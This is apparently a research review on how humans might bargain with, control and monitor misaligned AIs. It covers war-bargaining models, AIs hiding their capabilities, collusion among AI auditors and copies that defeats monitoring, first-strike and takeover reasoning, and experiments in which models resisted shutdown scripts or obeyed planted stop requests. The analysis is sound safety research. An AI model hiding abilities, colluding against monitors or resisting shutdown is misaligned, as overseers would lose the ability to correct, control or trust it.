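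Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs would agree on their odds of winning a war. An AI that thought it had an 80 per cent chance of winning would expect 0.64 from war, but humans who thought the odds were even would offer it at most 0.6. The two sides are likely to disagree because AI capabilities are hard to measure and no one has fought such a war before. Each side also has reason to bluff. Some people may assume that AIs will always be docile and see no need to bargain with them.

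Trust is a problem even if both sides know the odds, because AIs are likely to become more powerful. Suppose there are two periods, each with a pot worth 1, and a war in the first period settles both. The AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 90 per cent chance later, and war again destroys 20 per cent of what is at stake. Humans can expect 1.44 from fighting now (0.9 × 0.8 × 2). If they wait, the AI will be able to insist on at least 0.72 of the second pot, which leaves them at most 0.28. Even if the AI gave up the whole of the first pot, humans would get no more than 1.28 by waiting, so they attack.

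Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave humans 0.8 in each period. Humans would get 1.6 in total and the AI would get 0.4, more than the 0.16 it expects from war. But the AI can't credibly promise to accept 0.2 in the second period, when it could get much more by threatening to fight. It may also foresee the humans' attack and strike first. Goldstein adds that sudden jumps in capability are especially dangerous because gradual change leaves more room to adjust the terms.

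Some bargains between humans and an AI would shift power between them. Letting humans install an off-switch would weaken the AI in every later dispute, while letting the AI improve itself would strengthen it. Goldstein compares these bargains to disputes over strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would gain a decisive advantage. Goldstein expects the two sides to have trouble agreeing on bargains of this kind, which would include most checks, since a check usually includes some power to switch off or restrict an agent.

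Goldstein also worries that a conflict would be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities because each had cities to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be in the middle of our cities. To prevent war, Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, slowing their growth, and increasing trade so that peace is worth more to both sides. The argument covers AIs roughly as powerful as humans. Just as a bargaining model doesn't apply to people who step on anthills, Goldstein doesn't think it applies to much stronger AIs.

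### When the AI no longer needs people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what kind of peace humans could expect from a much more capable AI. Mutualism, a term from biology, is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other. An AI might keep the peace and still leave humans worse off than they were before it existed, because bargaining guarantees them only what they could get if bargaining failed.

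In Mohseni's model, humans need a share x_h of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI could produce a fraction θ of its full output without human help. If bargaining failed, humans could impose a cost on the AI, which γ expresses as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources and full human help. An AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them the share they need only if

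x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The right-hand side is the most the AI would give up to keep human cooperation and avoid conflict. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. In the version of the model Mohseni uses for calculations, humans then need a quarter of them to restore their standard of living. If the AI could produce 60 per cent of its output alone and humans could inflict a loss of 5 per cent, it would give up as much as 45 per cent, so a deal that meets this need is possible. If it could produce 90 per cent alone, it would give up only 15 per cent, which is too little. Even when such a deal is possible, an AI with enough bargaining power may give humans only what it takes to keep them working.

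The condition doesn't include the AI's capability. Mohseni assumes that capability matters indirectly, because more capable AIs will need less human help and will lose a smaller share of their output to a given amount of damage. For example, damage of 10 units is a tenth of an output of 100 but a thousandth of an output of 10,000. But people could remain useful for longer than Mohseni expects.

Once the AI needs no help and has nothing to fear, humans keep their standard of living only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents this by the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human welfare as opposed to its own goal. If the AI can get κ units of what it wants from all the resources, the weight must be at least

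κx_h / (κx_h + b),

where b is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. With x_h at a quarter, the weight must be at least 0.80 if κ is 10 and above 0.997 if κ is 1,000. The particular numbers depend on the units, but the minimum approaches 1 as κ grows, whatever the units are.

This conclusion relies on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to humans. Mohseni cites the arguments for instrumental convergence in partial support. They are reasons to think that more resources would help with almost any open-ended goal, but not that the benefit keeps growing in this way. Mohseni accepts that imperfect alignment is enough if the goal is satiable. An AI that could do everything it wanted with half of the world's resources would lose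 nothing by leaving a quarter to us.

Mohseni reaches a conclusion similar to Goldstein's about promises. Humans who can still halt the development of more capable AI will do so if they expect later terms to be worse than present ones, even if both sides could have gained by continuing. A binding commitment would solve this, but humans should obtain it while they still have leverage. A law that still bound the AI after they lost that leverage would need an enforcer, and if the enforcer is another AI, humans depend on how much that AI cares about them.

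Penalties must also offset the competitive advantage that AIs gain from being misaligned. If aligned AIs leave a quarter of their resources to humans and misaligned ones keep everything, the misaligned ones will grow faster unless they expect to lose at least a quarter of their resources in penalties. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and confiscate 40 per cent of the resources of each one caught, the average loss is only 20 per cent, so misalignment spreads.

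### Raising the reward or lowering the odds

In the simple model, a designer can make obedience more attractive by raising x or lowering p. Carlsmith calls both "option control" because they change what the agent can do without changing its motives.

The share x of all resources that an agent must be offered to obey depends on its goal. If a takeover has a 50 per cent chance of success, an agent whose value rises as the square root of its resources will obey for a little over 25 per cent. An agent whose value rises in proportion to its resources needs more than half. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two further problems with offering that much. An agent with half the universe would be well placed to seize the rest, and it might never believe that humans would hand over so much.

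Lowering p works on every agent in the table, so it requires less knowledge of the goal. But a designer who knows nothing about the goal has to plan for the worst case and keep the chance of success below 1 per cent if the agent receives 1 per cent of resources. The designer also needs to know how capable the agent is and how it judges its own chances. An agent that overestimates them may revolt when it would have done better to obey. An agent that suspects a tempting opportunity is a test will rate its chances lower, which helps the designer.

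Capability may also be hard to determine because an AI may hide its abilities. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has reason to hide its abilities when it would lose little by doing so and humans are unlikely to notice. This is true of aligned AIs too, if they value continuing, so humans could not use concealment to judge whether an AI was misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

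### Training agents to be cautious

Designers could also try to change how the agent values resources. Forethought proposes training AIs to be risk-averse, so that they prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Their final goals could be anything, as long as each additional dollar mattered less to them than the one before.

The report illustrates this with the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the agent's wealth in dollars. Utility rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1, even if the agent owns the universe. A rebellion with a 50 per cent chance of success therefore has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5. If the agent thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay it as promised, an offer of $394 has an expected utility of 0.51 × 0.9806, or slightly more than 0.5, so the agent accepts. Spread over time, the payment comes to about 10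 cents a day.

The designer doesn't need to get the curve exactly right. If the agent were 10,000 times less risk-averse, the necessary offer would be about $3.94 million, which could still be a good price for the work of a very capable AI. But an agent that is too cautious might steal $10 with near certainty rather than rely on a larger but less certain payment. No offer is large enough if the agent thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay, so the method works best before AIs become extremely powerful.

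Forethought conjectures that this training would change an agent's final goals as well as its behaviour. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible and knows that twice the resources would make twice as many. It has no reason to be cautious with resources. Training can make it truly cautious only by changing its goal, its beliefs or its rationality, and mistaken or irrational agents would do badly at their other tasks. But Forethought acknowledges that an ambitious agent could fake caution until it saw a real chance of taking over.

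Developers can't assume that models will be cautious without such training. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) let language models choose between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens, which is fairly cautious given its average payoff of 10, but OpenAI's full-size models were risk-neutral by GPT-5.6. Most of the other 2026 models tested also came close to maximising the expected amount. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. If the risk-neutral models valued real resources the same way, they would belong in the first row of the table, with the lowest threshold for defiance. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. Their gambles also all had even odds, while an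 attempted takeover might have a low chance of success.

Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned in small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it hypothetical choices with astronomically large prizes. It chose the safe option about 2 per cent of the time before training, and between 46 and 67 per cent of the time after training with three of the methods. This is a large improvement, but an agent that still gambled a third of the time with such high stakes would not be safe.

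In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they were always shown the description. The two Gemma models learned the character well, while the two Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions. On questions in unfamiliar formats, however, the best Qwen versions did far better than models trained directly on gambles. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down good bets.

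All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate reward. This could help by making long plots less attractive, but it would also make future wages less attractive, and several arguments for trade depend on agents being patient. A designer who relies on training therefore has to find out what else the training changed.

### Agents that are easy to satisfy

Some AIs may already have goals that a developer could easily satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) gives the example of an AI that wants a high score on each task and doesn't care what happens after that. Developers could promise it a nearly perfect score as long as they don't catch it doing anything dangerous, with a small bonus for good work. It would then have little to gain by cheating or seizing control of the scoring.

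Developers would find the right payment by offering the AI real choices, perhaps looking for a reward that it values as much as a 99 per cent chance of the best thing they could cheaply give it. If all its unintended goals could be satisfied this cheaply, it would defy them only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that they would keep paying. With 90 per cent confidence, the threshold is about 89 per cent. The agent whose value rises in proportion to resources would revolt if its chance of success were above 1 per cent.

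This method requires far more knowledge of the agent than the others, because the developer must discover what it wants. In a small trial, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one of two attempts and refused to choose in the other. Some preferences are also hard to test honestly. A developer can offer a different score on every task, but can't promise to store a model's weights forever in one test and refuse to store them in the next.

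An AI may also have several goals, only some of which are easy for the developer to satisfy. Redwood Research imagines an AI whose motivation is 90% a desire for high scores and 10% a desire for long-term power. Once it has high scores, the desire for power could drive most of its behavior. The desire for high scores would still make it reluctant to get caught, but the developer would have satisfied only the harmless desire. To rule this out, the developer would need good evidence that nearly all of the AI's unintended goals are easy to satisfy, which is harder than finding one that is.

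## Whether agents with different goals would compete or combine

An agent's chance of overcoming a check depends partly on what other agents do. Ten AIs that report on each other each have poor odds of succeeding, but they may succeed if they act together. Yudkowsky expects AIs far more capable than us to cooperate with each other and leave humans out, while Drexler thinks designers can prevent this. In the online discussion of Drexler's proposal, people disagreed largely about whether AIs that want the same resources would be rivals.

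### Rivals for the same resources

One side argued that two AIs with unrelated long-term goals are almost certain to be enemies. If one wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips and the other wants staples, whatever one gains the other loses. Any alliance would last only until one AI was strong enough to destroy the other. On this view, humans would be one more party with different goals, so an AI would have no more reason to side with another AI than with us.

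The other side replied that the two AIs agree about some outcomes, which they couldn't do if their interests were exactly opposed. Suppose each AI values owning the universe at 1 and anything else at 0. If humans switch off both, each gets 0. If the AIs remove the humans and then toss a coin for the universe, each can expect 0.5, so both prefer the coin toss. They would be indifferent only if the other AI's victory were worth −1 to each, making the coin toss worth 0 on average. But to a paperclip maximiser, a universe full of staples is no worse than one run by humans.

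The first side answered that either humans or one of the two AIs will eventually own the universe, so the three parties' payoffs always add up to 1. That may be roughly right if nobody wants only a small part of the universe and war destroys little of it. But it doesn't make the AIs enemies, because when three parties compete for a fixed total, any two can gain at the expense of the third. The convergent drives give all three a reason to want the same resources, but they don't determine which two will combine.

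One participant suggested making the AIs true enemies by giving them exactly opposite goals, such as maximising and minimising the number of paperclips. Reversing a mathematical formula is easy, but Yudkowsky replied that the plan would require far more control over an AI's goals than present training methods allow, and he thought it dangerous to try.

### Three parties and three possible alliances

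Suppose humans, a paperclip AI and a staple AI are equally strong, and any two can defeat the third. Fighting would destroy 10 of the world's 100 units of resources, and the winners would divide the other 90.

If the paperclip AI and the staple AI agree to take 45 each, humans get nothing. Humans can then offer the paperclip AI 50 and keep 40, which is better for both of them. The staple AI, now left out, can offer humans 45. This could go on indefinitely, because the party left out can always offer one of the partners more than it is getting. If the three parties differ only in what they want, humans belong to two of the three possible alliances and are no more likely than either AI to be left out.

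In practice the parties will differ in other ways. The paperclip AI has to consider whether an alliance would win and whether its partner would keep its word. If it gets nothing when either fails, its offers might compare like this:

| Offer to the paperclip AI | Share offered | Chance of winning | Chance the partner keeps its word | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staple AI, equal division | 45 | 100% | 90% | 40.5 |
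| Humans, equal division | 45 | 100% | 60% | 27 |
| Humans, who keep only 10 | 80 | 100% | 60% | 48 |
| The same offer from weaker humans | 80 | 70% | 60% | 33.6 |
| The same offer from weaker but more trusted humans | 80 | 70% | 90% | 50.4 |

Humans can make up for being less trusted by asking for a smaller share. But if the AI's chance of both winning and receiving the units were below 45 per cent, even an offer of all 90 would be worth less to it than the 40.5 it could expect from an equal division with the other AI. Humans therefore cannot outbid an equal division between the AIs once they are less than half as reliable a partner as the other AI.

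Weak humans would be less help to the paperclip AI in the fight, but they would also be less able to cheat it afterwards. A victorious staple AI might attack the paperclip AI, while humans alone could not. Their weakness also makes it hard for humans to collect their share. Even if they thought the paperclip AI had only a 20 per cent chance of leaving them their 10 units, they would do better by making the offer than by getting nothing.

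An AI that cares slightly about people is easier for them to recruit as an ally. If the paperclip AI valued human survival as much as 15 units of resources, an equal division with equally strong humans would be worth 27 + 15 = 42 to it, and it would choose them over the staple AI. Some participants in the discussion hoped that a few partly aligned AIs could start a coalition in this way. If one wanted to preserve humans but remove their pleasure, and another wanted to preserve them and increase it, a natural compromise would be to leave people as they are. A sceptic could still imagine 20 AIs killing everyone and dividing the universe, where the only difference is that people might have liked a little of what the AIs then built.

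The staple AI can also improve its offer, but to match the last row of the table it would have to offer 56 units and keep 34. It could then expect only 30.6 units itself, and humans could tempt it with the same offer of 80 units. Since bidding alone never settles who combines with whom, the first two parties to make an agreement they cannot easily break may win. This favours parties that negotiate quickly and often, which are likely to be the AIs.

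A market might avoid the need for alliances. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a mechanism of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves type. Each agent states how much it values each outcome, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total value. An agent whose bid changes the result pays for the loss this causes the others. As paperclip production starts to threaten other agents, they will bid more to stop it. If further production is worth 5 to the paperclip maximiser and five other agents would each pay 2 to prevent it, production stops.

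This bidding scheme uses the rivalry between agents well, but bidders can defeat it by acting together. Suppose two AIs would each gain 1 from removing a check that is worth 5 to humans. If everyone bids honestly, the check stays. If each AI bids 10 instead, the check is removed and neither AI pays anything, because a bidder pays only if its bid changes the result, and either AI's bid would have beaten the humans' 5 without the other.

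### Drexler's conditions for collusion

Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested superintelligence. He answers with a list of conditions that help collusion and a matching list of conditions that disrupt it. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats both lists with new comments from 2025. The last column of this table applies these conditions to copies of a single model.

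| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Many copies may decide as one |
| A plot can survive some defectors | One defector ruins the plot | Copies in the same position will rarely disagree |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | As similar as two agents can be |
| Free communication | A few restricted channels | Each can guess what the others will do without a message |
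| Repeated dealings in which actions are visible | Single decisions that others can't easily observe | Designers can still arrange this |
| Everyone knows the circumstances | Designers withhold relevant knowledge | All know what the model learned in training |

Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to choose arrangements that disrupt collusion. Several different systems can propose plans while others look for faults, which improves the answers even if no systems are colluding. A developer can restrict communication to what each task requires and use a fixed version of each model that keeps no memory between problems. Humans would use advice from competing systems to choose among the plans.

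A designer does not need to know the AIs' final goals for this to work, as long as each AI wants something it would lose if a plot failed. Suppose a plot stays secret only if every auditor keeps silent, and each auditor independently has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. The plot has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret with one auditor, 59 per cent with five and 12 per cent with 20.

But if the 20 auditors are copies that all reach the same decision, the plot still has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret, the same as with one auditor. Critics of Drexler's proposal considered this kind of collusion fairly likely. An AI that wants the world to contain more paperclips has no conflict with a copy that wants the same thing, and it may reason that the copy will make the same decision it does. Copies that each want a high score for themselves are more like rivals, since one can gain at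 another's expense.

Drexler agrees that a designer must often treat several copies as a single source of information. He would give opposing roles, such as designer and tester, to systems that are not copies of each other. Where copies are unavoidable, he would keep them from passing new information to each other and deny them a shared clock so they couldn't time their actions together. Auditors could also rerun a copy many times from a saved state under different conditions, so a copy that couldn't tell a test from the real occasion would risk being caught whenever it lied.

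Models from different companies are less alike than copies of one model but more alike than unrelated agents. Their developers train them separately but on much of the same text, so they may share a good deal of knowledge and many habits of reasoning. Twenty such models are equivalent to more than one independent auditor, but probably fewer than 20. A designer can't work out the number from the arithmetic above, because it depends on how often the models would make the same choice.

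Adding actors can also make matters worse if a plot doesn't need all of them. Dictators often purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a larger circle makes it easier for a rebel to find enough supporters for a coup. Drexler's first two conditions must therefore hold at the same time, and more auditors help only if a few honest ones can stop the plot.

### Fear of a stronger agent

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2017) gives a different reason to expect rivalry. A paperclip maximiser that wants more power may have to build or become a different AI, and it would then face the same control problem that humans face with it.

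Gans starts from an economy in which nobody trades and the strong take what they like from the weak. An AI that is stronger than every human and can always use more resources takes everything. Gaining that strength uses up resources, so a weak AI will pursue it only if the gain is worth the resources used. If each increase in power brings in more than it uses up, the AI keeps going until it controls everything, an outcome Gans calls the paperclip apocalypse.

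Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in power. If a paperclip maximiser switched on such a specialist, the specialist would use whatever it seized to gain still more power. It would also be stronger than the maximiser, which would end up with no resources and no paperclips. A maximiser that foresaw this would leave the specialist switched off. It would still build research AIs, because it could withhold resources from them and they would have the same reason not to build a power-seeker. Gans concludes that such AIs would get their resources by trading with humans.

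The paperclip maximiser might try to build a specialist that hands over its gains and then switches itself off. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be quite sure that it was no longer needed. Since switching itself off would be irreversible, it would keep gathering power in case it was still needed.

The argument holds only if this failure is nearly certain. Suppose the paperclip maximiser has 10 units of resources and can spend 1 of them on a specialist that would seize another 90. If the specialist obeys, the maximiser ends up with 99 units. If it disobeys, the maximiser ends up with nothing. A maximiser that values resources in proportion to their quantity will take the risk if it sees more than about a 10 per cent chance of obedience, but one that is nearly satisfied with 10 units will not. Gans's conclusion is therefore weakest for the insatiable agent in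 the paperclip story.

The argument also depends on assuming that self-improvement creates an agent with different goals. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans (2018) acknowledges that it would not apply to an AI that could learn and still bind itself to its original goals. He adds that people also face the older danger of somebody deliberately building an AI to acquire power. The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, similarly argues that AIs' incentives to improve themselves are less straightforward than the classic arguments assume. If so, Omohundro's drive towards self-improvement can conflict with the drive to keep one's goals unchanged.

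Gans's model leaves out alliances, but the same reasoning would apply to them. An AI that won't create a stronger agent because it might lose control of it should also hesitate to make an ally stronger. It should be just as wary of handing its resources to a successor it builds jointly with other AIs, unless it can check the successor's goals much better than Gans expects.

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first powerful AI would eliminate its rivals before they could defend themselves. An attack succeeds if it takes less time than the second AI's lag in development plus the time that AI needs to prepare a defence. If the second AI is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to defend itself, an attack that takes 6 days will almost certainly succeed. If the lag is only 15 days and the attack takes 30, the second AI will be ready after about 18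 days, and the attack has very little chance of succeeding.

An AI that might win may still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. If it instead values a failed attack at 50, because the victims can do little in return, it attacks if its chance is above 20 per cent.

More rivals make an attack less attractive. If an AI has an independent 92 per cent chance of defeating each rival, it has a 66 per cent chance of defeating all five rivals and a 43 per cent chance of defeating all ten. If it needs at least a 60 per cent chance of success to attack, it would attack five rivals but not ten. It may also not know whether it is the most advanced AI. If another AI might already be preparing an attack, defence becomes more urgent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour a world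 with many AIs, each unsure of its position.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would be safer in a world with many AIs than in a world with one dominant AI. If each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, a single dominant AI gives humans a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, while in a large population about 10 per cent of the AIs would take our side. Small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and humans might do the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humans could instead become casualties of a long war among AIs.

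Whether that 10 per cent matters depends on how the other 90 per cent divide. If they form two hostile blocs of 45 per cent each, any two of the three groups make a majority, so the small group is as useful an ally as either bloc. If the 90 per cent act together, the small group has no influence. In the models, each AI decides independently whether to attack, so the models explain why AIs might leave each other alone but don't cover whether several would attack humans together.

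### Cartels and the race to confess

Competition authorities have experience turning partners against each other. Companies in a cartel agree to keep prices high, but each can profit by betraying the others. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess escapes most or all of the punishment.

Suppose the cartel is worth 10 to a company, the fine is 30, and confessing first leaves it with 0. Keeping quiet has an expected value of 10 − 30p, where p is the chance of conviction by any route. The company keeps quiet if p is below one third. An investigation raises p, and so does suspicion that another member is about to confess.

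Economists have trouble measuring how well this works, because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. A rise in convictions could mean that the authorities are catching more cartels or that companies are forming more of them. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, built a model to distinguish between these explanations and applied it to all the US indictments and similar court filings in cartel cases from 1985 to 2005. The United States strengthened its leniency programme in 1993, and the results were consistent with leniency both exposing existing cartels and deterring new ones.

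The economist Steffen Brenner found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme made collusion harder, though his data ended in 2003, soon after an important reform. In laboratory experiments, where researchers can also see undetected cartels, leniency generally leads to fewer cartels and more confessions. In some experiments, the cartels that still formed charged higher prices.

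The timing of confessions suggests that leniency depends heavily on ordinary detective work. Economists estimate that between 80 and 90 per cent of leniency applications to the US Department of Justice came after it had opened an investigation. In the example above, a company that puts its chance of conviction at 10 per cent expects a payoff of 7 from silence, so it doesn't confess. If an investigation raises the chance to 50 per cent, the expected payoff from silence falls to −5, and the company confesses even if it trusts its partners completely. Leniency in the US also offered relief from severe penalties. The share of individuals in convicted cartels who went to jail rose from 37 per cent in the 1990s to around 70 per cent after 2010.

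A reward for the first AI to expose a plot wouldn't require much knowledge of the AI's final goals, since almost any agent would rather have resources than lose them. But investigators would have to be able to find plots without help and watch for minor confessions that conceal something bigger. In one economic model, companies may form small "sacrificial" cartels and confess to them to protect more valuable ones. An AI could similarly win trust by exposing trivial misconduct.

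The method is harder to use on AIs. A company that confesses goes back to ordinary business, but an AI that confesses to a plot has revealed that it is misaligned, and its developers will want to retrain it. Immunity would have to include a believable promise not to retrain it. Copies with the same goals may not race each other to confess, because each gains from whatever reward another receives. A successful cartel also only raises its members' profits and leaves the authorities in place, while a plot that removed the authorities would bring a much larger gain and end the threat of punishment.

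### Parties that cross the branches

Madison expected officials to defend the powers of their own department. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes challenge this in their Harvard Law Review article *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, arguing that political parties give officials in different branches a common interest. Members of Congress who belong to the president's party may gain more from the president's success than from the power of Congress, so the branches compete mainly when different parties control them.

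Congressional investigations are one way to test this. The political scientists Doug Kriner and Eric Schickler report at Good Authority that they identified every congressional investigation of the executive between 1898 and 2014, totalling nearly 12,000 days of hearings. Congress investigated more when another party held the presidency, and the difference was greatest when the parties were highly polarised. Between 1937 and 1980, when conservatives from both parties often worked together, Congress regularly investigated presidents of the majority's own party. For example, the Democratic senator William Fulbright investigated Lyndon Johnson's interventions in Vietnam and the Dominican Republic.

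*Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* also found more House investigations between 1947 and 2004 under divided government than when one party controlled both branches. According to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014), the political scientists David Parker and Matthew Dull measured investigations over the same years by their number, their length in days and the pages they published.

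In an apparent exception, MacDonald and McGrath (2016) found that congressional oversight tends to surge when one party gains control of both branches after divided government. But committees then look back at what agencies did under the previous president, so they are still overseeing the other side. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, argues that scholars have gone too far in dismissing Madison, because conflicts within parties also matter to the separation of powers. Kriner and Schickler's middle period supports that view.

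For AI, this suggests that giving a system the job of monitoring another doesn't give it an interest in finding anything. If both run on the same model, they may resemble a Congress and a president from one party. Kriner and Schickler explain that most members of Congress avoid damaging a president of their own party because doing so hurts their chances of re-election. A developer could accidentally create a similar common interest by retiring a whole family of models whenever one was caught plotting, because an AI monitor from that family would then have the same reason to keep quiet. Penalising only the offender would remove that reason, as long as the monitor didn't share the offender's goals.

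The comparison is limited because parties hold officials together through elections, careers and long personal association, and AIs may have no equivalent. AIs could also have stronger ties than those within any party, such as identical goals. But the American record shows that officials can stop acting as rivals while the rules that created their rival offices remain in force.

### Rival armies

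Rulers who fear a coup often keep a presidential guard, militia or secret police outside the regular army's chain of command. A coup depends largely on expectations, since officers will join if they think others will and hold back if they expect resistance. A separate force makes resistance more likely, especially if its commanders would lose their positions under a military government.

But a ruler who starts to build such a force may provoke the coup it is meant to prevent, because officers who would otherwise wait for a better opportunity have reason to act before the force is ready.

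The features that make these forces useful resemble Drexler's conditions, particularly separate command and limited communication. Designers can impose both on AIs, perhaps more thoroughly than on soldiers, who can meet in private. But soldiers may refuse to fire on fellow citizens, and a ruler's guard knows that its privileges depend on that ruler. AIs assigned to check each other may lack both of these reasons to resist a takeover, so their designer would have to make the monitor's rewards depend on the survival of the human authority.

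An AI that learns of plans for an independent monitor may expect its chances of success to fall and act before the monitor is in place, much as the humans in Goldstein's account attack before the AI grows stronger. A developer would be safer installing the monitor before the agents it watches are capable enough to threaten anyone.

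## What experiments on current AI systems show

Arguments about trade, revolt and collusion mostly concern imagined agents, but researchers have begun to look for the same behaviour in real ones. They usually study language-model agents that run commands on a computer to finish a task. If these agents have the convergent drives, they should sometimes avoid shutdown or collect permissions and resources without being asked.

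### Maths problems and a shutdown script

The best-known test, described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), comes from Palisade Research, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

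Clearer instructions made a large difference. When the user's message told models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Developers can also put rules in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that outranks anything the user types. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article, reports that most models in the same tests resisted more when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt. People who hope to govern agents through standing rules would have expected the move to reduce resistance.

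Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind attribute most of the resistance to unclear instructions. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), they built a similar test in which the shutdown would come before the model could submit its answers. Their measure was stricter, counting a model as complying only if it immediately ran the command that triggered the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 per cent of episodes, and in 84 per cent when the instructions warned it in advance and asked it to comply. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else and that it should comply by running the command, it did so in all 1,000 episodes. It did so again when they added that a newer model would replace it.

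Another of their experiments is more informative about motives. They used the unclear instructions again but shut the model down after it had handed in its answers. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time, although a model that valued its survival for the sake of future tasks would still have had a reason to resist.

Critics replied that instrumental convergence predicts the original result, because a model with a task has a reason to avoid shutdown until the task is done. An explicit order can outweigh that reason without removing it. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the test was evidence only of a narrow motive that lasts as long as the task, not of a general tendency to preserve oneself in any situation.

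The critics replied that an agent that works out in each new task that survival is useful would be about as dangerous as one that always wants to survive. But the difference matters to someone designing checks on these agents, because if the motive comes from the task, whoever sets the task can also give shutdown priority over completing it.

Gemini's written reasoning suggests a further difficulty, which is that a model that treats a shutdown notice as part of a puzzle may disable a switch it would leave alone elsewhere. In a third of the episodes where Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. The proportion was 89 per cent among the smaller number of failures that followed an advance warning.

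Thorstad adds that nobody in the test faced significant harm, and that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of widespread resistance once the instructions were clear. Palisade Research has since reported similar resistance in a model that controlled a physical robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

### Requests that a model can verify

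A model may reasonably check who sent an order to stop, because attackers can hide false orders in the files an agent reads. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and let models check whether each request carried a trusted operator's signature. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions each, with six kinds of request at ten different points, for a total of 63,000 trials.

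Models failed to comply in 3.6 per cent of trials on Terminal-Bench 2, 0.8 per cent on another set of software tasks, and 1.4 per cent in sessions taken from real developers' work. The researchers also ran a smaller number of trials with no signature to check, and some in which they planted a false request in a file or query result.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request it could verify | Ignored a genuine request it could not verify | Obeyed a planted request |
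|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient in the first two columns, but it also stopped when most of the impostors told it to. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests when it could not verify them, but none when it could. This suggests that doubt about who sent the request explains some of the behavior that looks like a wish to survive. A designer can reduce that doubt with little effort by signing the requests.

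Doubt about whether a request was genuine doesn't explain all the failures, because 61 per cent of those in the developers' sessions came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Models often said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. None of the main categories of stated reasons concerned the model's own survival, though many responses gave no reason. In all three settings, models resisted least when the request said the task had been cancelled, which fits a motive that comes from the task.

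### Tests of several drives at once

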